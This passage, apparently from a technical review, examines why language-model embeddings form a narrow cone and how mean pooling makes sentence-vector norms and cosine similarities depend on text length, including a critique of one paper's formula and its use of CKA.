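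But a model can have a cone without important outliers. In the final layer of multilingual BERT, on Wikipedia sentences, the random-pair cosine was 0.61. Seven coordinates were outliers by the usual definition (more than three standard deviations from the mean), and together they contributed only about 0.10 of that cosine. Most of that cone is an offset spread over many coordinates. In the final layer of XLM-R, by contrast, two coordinates contributed 0.98 of a random-pair cosine of 0.99. These results support Hämmerl and colleagues' conclusion that outliers are one form of anisotropy among others.

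### Clusters inside the cone

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, found it surprising that language models work so well if nearly all their vectors are alike. They identified isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces and argued that isotropy exists within them. On this view, the vectors form a cone overall but still spread out in many directions within each cluster.

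Rajaee and Pilehvar tested the idea by grouping token vectors with k-means and centring each group separately. With 20 groups, the partition score rose from 0.010 to 0.262 for BERT and from 0.015 to 0.603 for RoBERTa. For GPT-2 it stayed near zero, which contradicts what Cai and colleagues found. Rajaee and Pilehvar attribute the contradiction to the use of cosine. After local centring, GPT-2's vectors lay along a line in both directions, like the stretched cloud in the first table, so their average cosine was near 0 even though the cloud was far from isotropic.

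Some of the improvement for BERT and RoBERTa would appear even in data with no real clusters. Subtracting 20 group means instead of one removes more of the variance and leaves smaller vectors, and the partition score rises when a cloud of vectors shrinks, even if its shape stays the same.

Clustering also limits how isotropic the vectors can be overall. Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, show that strict isotropy, as IsoScore measures it, requires the absence of clusters. The centres of ten clusters differ along at most nine directions, so all the variance between clusters falls on those nine. Suppose the clusters are perfectly round in 768 dimensions, and half of the total variance lies between them, spread equally over the nine directions. Then k is about 35 and the IsoScore is only 0.04. A low score may just mean that the model groups its vectors, which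 is useful for sorting words into categories.

The clusters in real models reflect grammar as well as meaning. Rajaee and Pilehvar found that most clusters contained punctuation and that verbs clustered by tense. They compared occurrences of the same verb in a corpus with labelled word senses. In BERT, two uses with the same tense but different meanings were on average 14.24 apart, while two with the same meaning but different tenses were 14.87 apart. The order was the same in GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The margins are small, but tense affected the distance between vectors more than word sense did.

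### Predicting tokens and the problem of rare ones

The oldest explanation for the cone comes from the way language models learn to predict tokens. At each position, the model takes its final vector h and compares it with an output vector w_k for every token k in the vocabulary. The probability it gives to token k is

p_k = exp(h·w_k) / Σⱼ exp(h·wⱼ).

Training minimises −log p_y, where y is the correct token. The gradient of this loss is (p_y − 1)h for the correct token's output vector w_y, and p_k h for the output vector of any other token k. Gradient descent subtracts these gradients, so each step pulls w_y towards h and pushes every other output vector away from h in proportion to its token's probability.

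A rare token is almost never the correct one, so nearly all updates to its output vector push it away from whatever h the text produces. If the vectors h share a direction, even slightly, the output vectors of rare tokens all drift the opposite way and end up close together. Gao, He and colleagues (2019) called this the representation degeneration problem. Many models also use weight tying, where the output vectors double as the input embeddings, so the drift also changes the network's input.

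The probabilities add up to 1, so the updates to all output vectors add up to zero. Under plain gradient descent the average of the table therefore doesn't move. The many rare tokens each shift a little one way, and the few frequent ones shift a long way in the other. Random pairs from the vocabulary consist mostly of rare tokens, so their average cosine can still rise. (The optimisers used in practice rescale updates, so the balance is no longer exact.)

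Several findings fit this account. Hämmerl and colleagues cite Yu and colleagues (2022), who found that the embeddings of rare tokens became anisotropic first during training, and Puccetti and colleagues (2022), who linked outlier coordinates to token frequency. Hämmerl and colleagues also found that, in the final layer of multilingual BERT, the average cosine between random sentence pairs tended to be higher for languages with less training data: 0.49 in English, 0.56 in Spanish, 0.60 in Turkish and 0.69 in Swahili. Sundanese is an exception, with less data than Swahili but a lower cosine, 0.64.

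Among the embedding tables that Shravan measured, the three from models with weight tying (Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2) had higher average cosines than the two from models without it (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B). The account predicts this difference, though the tied models are also much smaller. But the Qwen3-32B table is nearly isotropic, while token vectors in the intermediate layers of Qwen3-8B, a smaller model of the same family, lie in a very narrow cone. The cone in those layers must come from something other than a degenerate input table.

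Positional embeddings, the vectors that tell the network where each token stands, may be another source, at least of outlier coordinates. According to Hämmerl and colleagues, Luo and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa models with and without them. The version without them had no outliers, though it was also much worse at predicting text. This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because it removed the suspected cause, but the link remains unconfirmed. Another study seemed to provide a counterexample when it found no outliers in multilingual BERT, which has positional embeddings, but this is now doubtful because Hämmerl and colleagues found some in a different version of that model.

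### Does self-attention cause it?

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested the rare-token account on four kinds of model that read characters or bytes. These models should not suffer from rare tokens, because there are few distinct characters or bytes. They measured the random-pair cosine in each kind, and all had a marked cone in at least one layer. The models that both read and predicted characters or bytes seemed to have narrower cones than those that predicted words or pieces of words.

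They then tested speech and vision models. In three speech models (wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper), the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer. Two of the four vision Transformers, ViT and MiT, had low cosines in every layer, but the other two did not. The convolutional networks, which don't use attention, were isotropic except for ResNet-50.

This shows that a cone can form without rare tokens in the vocabulary. Attention isn't sufficient for a cone, because ViT has attention and hardly any cone. It isn't necessary either, since ELMo and Mamba have cones without it, so "inherent" is too strong a word for this pattern.

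Godey and colleagues also tested whether the cones came from an offset, or drift, by checking in each model whether the norm of the average vector rose and fell with the random-pair cosine from layer to layer. They found no significant correlation for GPT-2, HuBERT and several other models, and concluded that drift does not explain every cone. But they averaged the raw vectors, whereas the random-pair cosine depends on m, the mean of the normalised vectors, and is high only when ‖m‖ is large. The norm of the raw mean also depends on the overall scale of the vectors, which can change from layer to layer, so the missing correlation may reflect only those changes in scale.

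Their more direct evidence comes from an untrained Transformer layer, randomly initialized as in BERT. They fed it random token vectors and added the same vector b to each, increasing the norm of b in steps. At every step, the output vectors had a slightly higher average cosine than the input vectors. The attention weights also became sharper as b grew, so each position gave more weight to a few tokens and less to the rest. The effect was small when b was small.

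A short calculation suggests why. Write each input vector as b + eᵢ, where eᵢ is the part specific to token i. Leaving out scaling and constant terms, the attention score that position i gives to position j is

(b + eᵢ)ᵀ M (b + eⱼ),

where M is a matrix built from the layer's weights. The softmax step compares the scores for different j, so the parts that don't involve j cancel. What remains is bᵀMeⱼ + eᵢᵀMeⱼ. The first part grows with b, which makes the weights sharper, but it is the same for every i. A large offset therefore pushes all positions to attend to the same few tokens.

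Godey and colleagues tracked queries and keys, the two sets of vectors whose dot products give the attention scores, across checkpoints from BERT's training. The average query and average key drifted along a common line, in similar directions in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last ones. Attention also became sharper overall. Godey and colleagues suggest that training favours sharp attention and that drift is a way of producing it. It is unclear which causes which, because sharpness and drift grew together and the researchers could follow only one family of models.

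In their reply, *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) reported that the larger models in Pythia, a family of open left-to-right language models, have isotropic embedding spaces. They attributed this to the final normalisation layer. A Transformer can therefore learn to predict text well and still produce isotropic embeddings.

The counterexample may apply only to the end of the network. AIRI's *shape of learning*, a research institute's summary of experiments on several language models, reports that anisotropy in every left-to-right model was close to 1 in the central layers and lower at the beginning and end. The peak grew during training. The comparison of last-token vectors in the previous section, which left out the final layer, also found a clear cone in a Pythia model. Embeddings from the middle layers of a large Pythia model will therefore probably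 form a cone, though those from the last layer may not.

### Learning dynamics

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) give the most recent account in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*. They attribute anisotropy to how gradients act on uneven data. They tracked each token's input vector across training checkpoints, after the initial phase, and found that the vectors of frequent tokens stayed closer to their average position than those of rare tokens. In the left-to-right models, the correlation between log frequency and distance from the average was about −0.5. In two EuroBERT models it was −0.2 and 0.1, so the effect is weak or absent there.

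Bernas and colleagues assume that vectors near a given point lie close to a smooth curved surface. Over a small distance t, such a surface is almost flat, so a vector's displacement from the point has a part of size about t along the surface and a part of size about t² away from it. At t = 0.1, the second part is roughly a tenth of the first, depending on the curvature.

The gradient for a layer's weights is a product of the layer's input and an error signal. Directions in which the inputs vary more therefore receive larger updates. The layer learns to rely on the directions along the surface, its output carries them forward, and later updates favour them again. Frequent tokens have small displacements and contribute to many updates, so the imbalance would be strongest for them. Bernas and colleagues point out that the argument holds only for small t and early training.

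They tested it on ten language models. From early checkpoints they extracted the main directions in which token vectors varied, as a stand-in for the surface, and compared the size of the gradient along these directions with its size along equally many others. For the input to the middle layer of EuroBERT-610m, the ratio fell from 21.3 early in training to 2.3 late in training. For the input to the last layer, it fell from 20.6 to 1.6. Removing the main directions also made the gradients more isotropic, by 24% on an IsoScore-type measure in the middle layer early in training, while removing other directions made almost no difference. They conclude that the anisotropy arises early and then persists.

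The test would give a high ratio for any stretched cloud, even one formed without a curved surface or frequent tokens. The gradient contains the input vectors as a factor, so it is nearly always largest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. The results therefore support the feedback loop, in which uneven variance leads to uneven updates, more than they support the explanation of how the unevenness begins.

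This account also leaves the offset unexplained. Bernas and colleagues subtract the mean before computing the gradients, and their IsoScore-type measure does not depend on the mean. They explain why a cloud becomes stretched, but a stretched cloud centred at the origin has a random-pair cosine near 0. The rare-token and attention accounts describe a drift in a shared direction, which raises that cosine. Both could explain part of the offset. The offset is the part of the anisotropy that matters most for sentence embeddings, because mean pooling preserves it.

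## Why does the norm of a sentence vector depend on the sentence's length?

Mean pooling preserves the token vectors' common mean, but the differences between individual tokens partly cancel, and they cancel more when there are more tokens. Longer sentences therefore tend to have vectors with smaller norms. Researchers noticed this in averages of static word vectors before the Transformer existed.

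Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, trained classifiers to predict simple properties of a sentence, including its length, from its vector alone. They sorted 200,000 Wikipedia sentences into eight length classes, from 5–8 words up to 34–70 words. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 20.1% of the time. The classifier was right 45% to 65% of the time with averaged word2vec vectors, depending on the number of coordinates, and 82% to 87% of the time with vectors from an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

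The result for the averages surprised Adi and colleagues, because mean pooling divides by the number of words. One possible cause was vocabulary, since some words are more common in long sentences. To test this, they replaced every word with a random one from the dictionary. Accuracy fell only slightly, so the averages must reflect the number of words, whatever those words are. They then plotted the average norm against length for vectors with 300 coordinates, and the norm fell as sentences got longer.

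The proposed explanation treats the values averaged in each coordinate as random numbers centred roughly on zero. The average of many such numbers is usually closer to zero than the average of a few, so the coordinates of the sentence vector, and therefore its norm, tend to shrink as words are added. The effect should be strongest for short sentences, because the average over a long sentence is already close to its final value. The measured norms followed this pattern.

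A rough calculation shows why a classifier could use the norm to predict sentence length. If the 300 coordinates varied independently, the norms of sentences of one length would scatter by only about 4% around their expected value. The expected norm falls by 21% between 6.5 words, the middle of the shortest length class, and 10.5 words, the middle of the next, but by only 7% between 27.5 and 31.5 words. Classes of short sentences are therefore easy to separate by norm, while classes of longer sentences overlap more. Real word vectors are less regular, so the true scatter is probably larger.

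### The general formula

The explanation by Adi and colleagues needs coordinates centred near zero. In a Transformer the common mean is far from zero, so the calculation has to include it. Write the vector of token i as

hᵢ = μ + s + εᵢ.

Here μ is the common mean, s is the part that all tokens of this sentence share (its topic, for instance), and εᵢ is the part specific to token i. Suppose that the εᵢ are independent, average zero and have variance σ² in each of the d coordinates. The sentence embedding is then

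h̄ = μ + s + (ε₁ + … + εₙ) / n.

Every token contains μ and s, so both pass through the average unchanged. The average of n independent values has variance σ²/n, so the last term has an expected squared norm of σ²d/n. Its dot product with μ + s averages zero. This leaves ‖μ + s‖² + σ²d/n, and expanding the first term produces 2μ·s, which also averages zero over many sentences because s is a deviation from the common mean. The expected squared norm is therefore

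E‖h̄‖² = ‖μ‖² + ‖s‖² + σ²d/n,

where ‖s‖² now stands for its average over sentences. Mitra and Kumar derive the case s = 0 as a step in their proof about cosine similarity.

When s = 0 and μ = 0, the norm is proportional to 1/√n, so it falls by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, as a sentence grows from 5 tokens to 50. If s is still 0 but the noise ratio κ = σ²d/‖μ‖² is 1, the variation of a single token has as much energy as the common mean. The squared norm is then 1.2‖μ‖² at 5 tokens and 1.02‖μ‖² at 50, so the norm falls by only about 8%. Averaging doesn't shrink the common mean, so the larger the common mean, the less the norm depends on length.

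We can estimate κ from the cosine between random pairs of token vectors. In this model, two tokens from different texts have only μ in common, so their cosine is about ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + σ²d), which equals 1/(1 + κ). The table gives the resulting estimates for the token-level cosines that Timkey and van Schijndel measured in Word2vec, BERT and GPT-2 and that Holmström and colleagues measured in Qwen3-8B.

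| Vectors | Random-pair cosine | Estimated κ | Predicted fall in norm from 5 to 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No common mean | 0 | infinite | 68% |
| Word2vec | 0.130 | 6.7 | 30% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 0.98 | 8% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 0.13 | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 14 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1% |

These predictions are probably too high, because the random-pair cosine counts the sentence part s as variation, although averaging over a sentence leaves s intact. Their order still suggests that the norm effect is large for static word vectors and very small in the models with the narrowest cones. Length also changes the direction of sentence vectors, so an almost constant norm doesn't show that they are free of length effects.

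### The norm as a measure of agreement

The formula assumes independent tokens, and it assumes that s and σ² stay the same at every length. Another expression for the norm needs no assumptions at all. Multiplying out the square of the average gives

‖h̄‖² = (1/n²) Σⱼ Σₖ hⱼ·hₖ,

so the squared norm of an average equals the mean inner product over all pairs of tokens, including each token paired with itself. The same algebra earlier linked the random-pair cosine to the mean unit vector. Let q be the average squared norm of the tokens in a sentence, and p the average inner product between two different tokens. Then

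‖h̄‖² = p + (q − p) / n.

The norm of a mean-pooled vector thus measures how much a sentence's token vectors agree. If p and q stay the same as the text grows, the squared norm falls towards p. In a Transformer they may change, because attention makes every token vector depend on the rest of the text. If the token vectors of longer texts agreed more strongly, the norm could rise with length.

A long document that keeps changing the subject can also lose norm well after the token-level variation has averaged out. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) treats a document's embedding as an average of vectors for its parts, each already influenced by the others, and argues that averaging dilutes their meanings. In the token model, s is then itself an average. If a document had four parts with perpendicular vectors of equal norm, the average of the four would have half the norm of one.

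### What layer normalisation fixes

Most Transformers rescale each token vector separately with layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates from every coordinate and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies coordinate k by a learned gain γₖ and adds a learned bias βₖ. Geometrically, the subtraction and division put every vector on a sphere in the hyperplane perpendicular to the direction (1, 1, …, 1), and the gains and biases stretch and shift that sphere (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024, *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*).

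An average of several points on a sphere lies inside the sphere, and it lies deeper when the points are spread further apart. LayerNorm can therefore fix the norms of the token vectors without fixing the norm of their average. Hara and colleagues work this out for the case in which all coordinates share one gain γ and one bias β. Every token then has the squared norm d(γ² + β²), and

‖h̄‖² = d(γ² + β²) · (1 + (n − 1)c) / n,

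where c is the average cosine between different tokens of the text. Only n and c can now change the norm. With c = 0.3, the sentence vector has 66% of a token's norm at 5 tokens and 56% at 50. With c = 0.9, it has 96% and 95%. Past the first few tokens, a change in c can alter the norm far more than a change in length.

Shared gains and biases are realistic at the start of training, when the usual settings are γ = 1 and β = 0. Trained models depart from these settings, so their token norms vary somewhat. LayerNorm also adds the same β to every token vector, so any learned bias becomes part of the common mean, and averaging preserves it.

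The position of the LayerNorm also matters. BERT and RoBERTa apply it at the end of each layer, so the extracted vectors have just passed through it. GPT-2 and most later models apply it at the start of each step inside the layer, which leaves the layer's output unconstrained. Menary and colleagues give a reason why token norms might still be fairly even in such models. The attention step divides a vector by its whole norm, so if norms vary, one kind of information in the vector interferes with another. In models they trained on addition problems, about 90% of the norms were within 20% of the typical value.

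### The norm–variance trade-off

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, measured how tightly LayerNorm controls token norms. They averaged over the occurrences of one token in many sentences, where mean pooling averages over the tokens of one sentence, but the algebra is the same. For a given token, let Q be the mean squared norm of its vectors, M the squared norm of their mean, and V their total variance. An elementary identity links them:

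Q = M + V.

If Q is the same for every token, a larger M must come with a smaller V. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira checked this on about 12 million token vectors from 739,106 book sentences, using two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. In layer 6 of BERT, the tokens "once" and "winked" have nearly the same Q (494.1 and 485.6), but "once" has an M of 239.9 and a V of 254.2, while "winked" has an M of 404.5 and a V of 81.1. In the middle layer of the larger RoBERTa, a straight-line fit of V against M had a slope of −1.008 and explained 99.9% of the variation in V across tokens.

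The trade-off was much weaker in GPT-2, where the steepest slope was about −0.2 and the linear fit explained at most about half of the variation. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira attribute the difference to where each model applies LayerNorm, which fits the argument above.

They also interpret M as the strength of a token's meaning, because earlier work had linked the norms of word vectors to how informative the words are. But once LayerNorm fixes Q, a small M means only that a token's vectors differ a lot between contexts. M/Q, which is roughly the average cosine between a token's occurrences, is 0.49 for "once" and 0.83 for "winked". This resembles Ethayarajh's finding that "the", "of" and "to" have some of the lowest self-similarities. Common function words appear in many different contexts, so their average vectors have smaller norms whether or not their meaning is weak.

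By the identity, the average squared norm of a sentence's tokens equals the squared norm of the sentence embedding plus the spread of the tokens around it. This average hardly varies in BERT, so a sentence vector with a small norm means that the tokens are widely scattered.

When Yamagiwa and Shimodaira looked at all tokens together, the share of Q due to the common mean tended to grow with depth in all six models, so κ falls and the norm effect should fade in the upper layers. One of their side experiments tests this fairly directly. BERT splits rare words into several tokens, whose vectors some researchers average to represent the word. When Yamagiwa and Shimodaira did this, words with more tokens had smaller norms, especially in the early layers, and the pattern weakened in the deeper ones. This shows the averaging effect in a real Transformer, though only over the few tokens of a word.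 The pattern could weaken because the common mean gets stronger or because the tokens of one word become more alike, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

### Pooling without averaging

First-token and last-token pooling escape the derivation because they don't average. To see this in the formula, give token i the weight wᵢ, with weights that add up to 1. The expected squared norm becomes

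‖μ‖² + ‖s‖² + σ²d · (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

Mean pooling gives each of the n tokens a weight of 1/n, so the squared weights sum to 1/n. If one token has all the weight, the sum is 1 at any length. A learned weighted average gives a sum between 1/n and 1, depending on how many tokens receive substantial weight. If the model also ends with a LayerNorm, the norm of a first-token or last-token embedding should be nearly the same for all texts.

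Length can still affect such an embedding within the network. Attention also takes a weighted average of vectors derived from the tokens, and a longer text usually has more tokens to average over. The same kind of cancellation as in mean pooling can therefore happen inside a layer, although a later LayerNorm would remove its effect on the norm and leave only the effect on direction.

Mitra and Kumar found a length effect of this kind in CLIP, a model that matches captions to images and represents a caption by the vector of its end token. They compared 400 artificial captions of different lengths with one fixed image of random noise. Length explained 21% of the variance in cosine similarity when they used the end token's vector and less than 1% when they used mean pooling. They attribute the end-token effect to attention, though the experiment doesn't isolate attention as the cause. Cosine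 similarity ignores vector norms, so the results don't show whether the norms changed with length.

### Training that pulls tokens together

A strong common mean or a strong sentence part s can make the norm insensitive to length, because averaging preserves both. Contrastive training can produce a strong s.

The evidence comes from Hara and colleagues, whose score for the information that mean pooling loses combines two quantities. For a pair of texts, let d_μ be the squared distance between their normalised averages, divided by 4, and let d_Σ measure how different the spreads of their token vectors are, also on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is

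(1 − d_μ) · d_Σ,

which is high only when the averages are close but the spreads differ. One of their examples pairs a sentence about the settings of a Virginia Woolf novel with one about the parents of a Canadian. The score was 0.618 in BERT and 0.024 in GTE-base.

The average scores over all pairs show that training usually helps, but not always.

| Model before contrastive training | Score | Model after contrastive training | Score |
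|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.396 | SimCSE (mean pooling) | 0.193 |
| BERT | 0.396 | E5-base | 0.029 |
| BERT | 0.396 | GTE-base | 0.018 |
| MiniLM | 0.242 | GTE-small | 0.055 |
| MiniLM | 0.242 | all-MiniLM-L12 | 0.313 |
| MPNet | 0.117 | all-mpnet-base | 0.100 |

To find out why, Hara and colleagues measured the spread of a text's token vectors around their average, divided by the squared norm of that average. In the last layers of GTE-base this ratio approached zero, so all the tokens of a text had nearly the same vector. They then split each layer's contribution into three factors. Attention narrowed the spread about as much in BERT as in GTE-base, and the feed-forward step widened it by similar amounts in both models. The models differed clearly in the residual connection, which adds a step's input to its output. In GTE-base, the spread of the incoming vectors was small compared with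 the vector this addition produced.

Hara and colleagues suggest that this happens because contrastive training supervises only the average of a text's token vectors, though they leave the question open. That average is a more reliable signal if each token carries the same information, so training may favour similar token vectors. Across their 12 models, lower scores went with better results on a benchmark of 41 English tasks (rank correlation −0.678), but the models come from only four families, so this is modest evidence that the loss itself hurts performance.

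If all token vectors of a text are nearly equal, their average has nearly the same norm as each of them, however many there are. So the norm of a GTE-base embedding should hardly depend on length, even though the model's embeddings of random texts may point in quite different directions. We can't assume the same of all-MiniLM-L12, whose training left its token vectors more scattered by this score. Hara and colleagues did not plot norms against length for either model.

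Training can also be designed to put information into the norm. In *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, Feng and Watanabe (2026) trained retrievers (encoders that find documents for a query) with several similarity scores. A cosine score cancels the norms, so training does not reward adjusting them. When Feng and Watanabe normalised only the query, the model could learn to give relevant documents larger vectors. Contriever, a retriever they trained this way, scored 33.4 when the ranking used document norms and 27.3 when it ignored them. In such a model, a difference in norm between two documents may reflect learned relevance as well as length.

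### What direct measurements exist

Few studies have measured norm against sentence length in Transformer encoders, and there seems to be no published curve of norm against token count for a current sentence encoder. One reason is that many studies of length normalise the vectors first. Liu and Shu, for example, normalised every vector before comparing comments, which removed the norms from their data. The predictions in this section for BERT, GPT-2 and later models therefore rest mainly on the formula and on indirect evidence.

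The closest test is in *Probing with Noise* (Klubička and Kelleher, 2022). It used ten standard tasks from *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018), one of which asks a classifier to sort sentences into six length classes. The sentence vectors were averages of either GloVe word vectors or BERT's final-layer token vectors. Klubička and Kelleher isolated the norm by replacing each vector with random numbers scaled to the original norm, and isolated the direction by keeping it and randomizing the norm. Their accuracy measure is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

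With GloVe, the norm alone gave 0.548 on the length task, slightly but reliably above chance. This may understate what the norm contains, because the classifier had to infer it from the overall size of 300 random numbers. Klubička and Kelleher concluded that BERT's norm instead reflects whether a sentence contains a misplaced or substituted word. That is plausible if the norm measures agreement among tokens, since a word that doesn't fit may change that agreement, and the predicted effect of length in BERT is small. BERT's norms also varied relatively less over the ten datasets, from 7.2 to 13.3, a factor of about 1.8, while GloVe's ranged from 2.0 to 8.0, a factor of 4. These extremes have many possible causes, but a large common mean would reduce the relative variation in this way.

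BERT's mean-pooled vectors contain information about sentence length, at least in the early layers. In *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021), a model estimated the number of words in a sentence from its mean-pooled vector, and was exactly right for 91% of sentences in the first layer and 44% in the last. The tokens that end a sentence keep some of this information in later layers. Positional embeddings are a likely source of the length information, because the average of the first 5 differs from the average of the first 50, whatever the words are. The token model omits this effect because it assumes the same variation at every position.

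Klubička and Kelleher's other test on GloVe suggests how much information about length remains after L2 normalisation. The classifier scored 0.948 on the length task with the complete vectors and 0.938 when their norms were randomised, so most of the information about length was in the direction.

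## Why do longer texts still look more alike after normalisation?

Mean pooling leaves the embeddings of short texts further from the direction of the common mean μ than those of long texts. L2 normalisation changes an embedding's length but not its direction, so two long texts still lie closer to μ, and to each other, than two short ones do.

### The cosine–length formula

Mitra and Kumar worked out how large this effect should be. Take two unrelated texts with m and n tokens, and assume the token model of the previous section without its sentence part (s = 0). Their mean-pooled vectors are

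x̄ = μ + e and ȳ = μ + f,

where e and f are what remains of the token-level variation after averaging. The dot product is ‖μ‖² + μ·f + e·μ + e·f, and the last three terms average zero because e and f are random and unrelated. The expected squared norms are ‖μ‖² + σ²d/m and ‖μ‖² + σ²d/n. With hundreds of coordinates the actual norms stay close to these values, so we can divide the expected dot product by them:

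cos(x̄, ȳ) ≈ ‖μ‖² / √((‖μ‖² + σ²d/m)(‖μ‖² + σ²d/n)) = 1 / √((1 + κ/m)(1 + κ/n)).

Each factor 1/√(1 + κ/n) is the cosine of the angle between one text's vector and μ, so the tangent of that angle is √(κ/n). At κ = 1, a 5-token text lies about 24° from μ and a 50-token text about 8°. Normalisation cannot change these angles because the cosine already divides out the norms.

| Noise ratio κ | Two 5-token texts | One of 5 and one of 50 | Two 50-token texts | Rise from 5 to 50 |
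|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Similarity rises most with length at intermediate values of κ. When κ is very small, even short texts lie very close to μ, so length changes little. When κ is very large, there is hardly any common direction for long texts to approach. The rise between lengths m and n is largest at κ = √(mn). For 5 and 50 tokens, this is about 16, and the rise is 0.52.

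At κ = 0.1 the cosine rises by only 0.02, but that is nine tenths of the distance between the 5-token value and 1. Differences in meaning also change the cosine very little in such a narrow cone, so this small rise can still matter.

Real texts also have a sentence part s. For two unrelated texts of n tokens the formula becomes

cos ≈ 1 / (1 + ‖s‖²/‖μ‖² + κ/n).

The cosine now levels off below 1 as the texts get longer. If s is large compared with the token-level variation, as it can be after contrastive training, length has little effect on the cosine.

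### A ratio read the wrong way round

Mitra and Kumar treat the noise ratio ρ as a measure of anisotropy. They write that the length effect grows in proportion to ρ, which is right when ρ is small, and that a less anisotropic model should therefore show a smaller effect. That conclusion is backwards, because a stronger common mean makes the model more anisotropic but lowers ρ, which has ‖μ‖² in its denominator. Their starting assumption, that ‖μ‖ is much larger than σ√d, describes a strongly anisotropic model and implies a ρ well below 1.

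The slip matters most for the CLIP test in the previous section, where mean pooling left almost no length effect. Mitra and Kumar attribute this to CLIP's contrastive training, which they say lowers anisotropy and therefore ρ. But lower anisotropy would raise ρ, and the table shows that raising ρ from a small value makes the length effect larger. The effect would vanish only if ρ were very large or the sentence part were dominant.

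The CLIP test is also a poor check on the formula, because it compared captions with one fixed image instead of with each other. If g is the image's vector, the expected cosine is roughly cos(μ, g) / √(1 + κ/n). When μ, the captions' common direction, is nearly perpendicular to g, the expected cosine is close to zero at every length, however anisotropic the captions are.

The same reversal affects the paper's recommendation to reduce anisotropy in order to reduce ρ, because weakening the common mean μ raises ρ. An increase in ρ from 0.1 to 10, for instance, would widen the gap in expected cosine between pairs of 5-token texts and pairs of 50-token texts from 0.02 to 0.50. In the model, only removing μ completely brings the expected cosine to zero at all lengths.

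### Random vectors, code and translations

Mitra and Kumar first tested the formula without a language model. They generated 200 pairs of random token sequences with 4,096 coordinates, ‖μ‖ = 10 and σ = 1, so κ is about 41. One sequence always had 100 tokens and the other had between 100 and 333. By the formula, the cosine should rise from 0.71 to 0.79 as the second sequence gets longer, and they report that the measured cosines followed this prediction. This shows that averaging alone can produce a length effect, but it is not evidence about real text, because the vectors were generated to satisfy the formula's assumptions.

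The second test used 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Earlier work had found that code models' hidden states for other languages lie close to those for Python, and had taken this as a sign that the models work through Python internally. Mitra and Kumar measured this "Python proximity" in the middle layers of four models as a language's cosine with Python minus its average cosine with the other languages. The length ratio, which is the smaller token count divided by the larger, explained 72% of it in CodeLlama-7B, 75% in its Python version, 67% in CodeLlama-13B and 52% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The depth of the programs' syntax trees and the share of common tokens explained almost nothing more.

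These shares of variance are large, but the length effect behind them may still be small. When embeddings lie in a narrow cone, their cosines are all nearly equal, so even a tiny effect of length can explain most of the variation if it is regular.

The paper's explanation of the Python result also conflicts with its formula. Python solutions had the fewest tokens, and Mitra and Kumar conclude that this inflated their similarity to the other languages. But under the formula, a shorter text has a lower cosine with every other text. The positive relation they measured fits the formula, because Python looks furthest away when its solutions are much shorter than the others, and this effect shrinks as the lengths become equal. The length effect therefore makes Python look less central than it is, and cannot by itself explain why earlier studies found it central. The same objection applies to their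 critique of studies on multilingual models, where English has a similar role.

In Mistral-7B, a general language model, the length ratio explained 23% of the variance in cosine similarity between 442 English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for 428 German–English pairs. This supports a length effect but doesn't test the formula closely, because the formula is for unrelated texts and translations share their meaning.

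### Is CKA free of the problem?

Mitra and Kumar propose replacing mean-pooled cosine with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard way to compare two sets of vectors. Let the rows of X be the vectors of N items in one setting, and the rows of Y the vectors of the same N items in another. The matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ hold the dot products between all pairs of items. With the centring matrix H = I − (1/N)11ᵀ, which subtracts the average item from every item,

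CKA = tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) · tr(LHLH)).

The measure is close to 1 when items that are similar in X are also similar in Y. Researchers normally use it to compare two networks or two layers on many inputs. Mitra and Kumar used it to compare pairs of texts, with the tokens that occur in both texts as the items.

On the code problems, switching to CKA reduced the share of variance explained by length from 72% to 13% in CodeLlama-7B and reversed the sign of the length coefficient, from +0.86 to −0.37. On the translations, length explained less than 1% of the variance. Mitra and Kumar conclude that CKA is unaffected by length, but not all of their reasons hold.

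CKA has no pooling step, so token-level variation does not shrink as it does in an average. According to Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, CKA is unchanged by rotations and uniform scaling but not by invertible linear maps in general. A shift along μ is not a linear map, and CKA ignores it because the centring matrix H removes it.

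It is doubtful that Mitra and Kumar applied it. Their formula,

‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

is the usual shorthand for matrices whose columns already average zero, but the paper describes no centring step. It also lists as a limitation that linear CKA changes under translation, which is true only of the uncentred version. A third clue is that the paper gives separate results for CKA and an older measure, the RV coefficient. Murphy and colleagues describe the two as equivalent, yet on the same code problems the RV coefficient has a length coefficient of +0.51 and CKA one of −0.37. At least one of the two calculations must differ from the standard one.

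Without centring, the common mean dominates CKA much as it dominates cosine similarity. If every token vector is close to μ, all the entries of K and L are close to ‖μ‖², so the two matrices are nearly identical and CKA is near 1 for any pair of texts.

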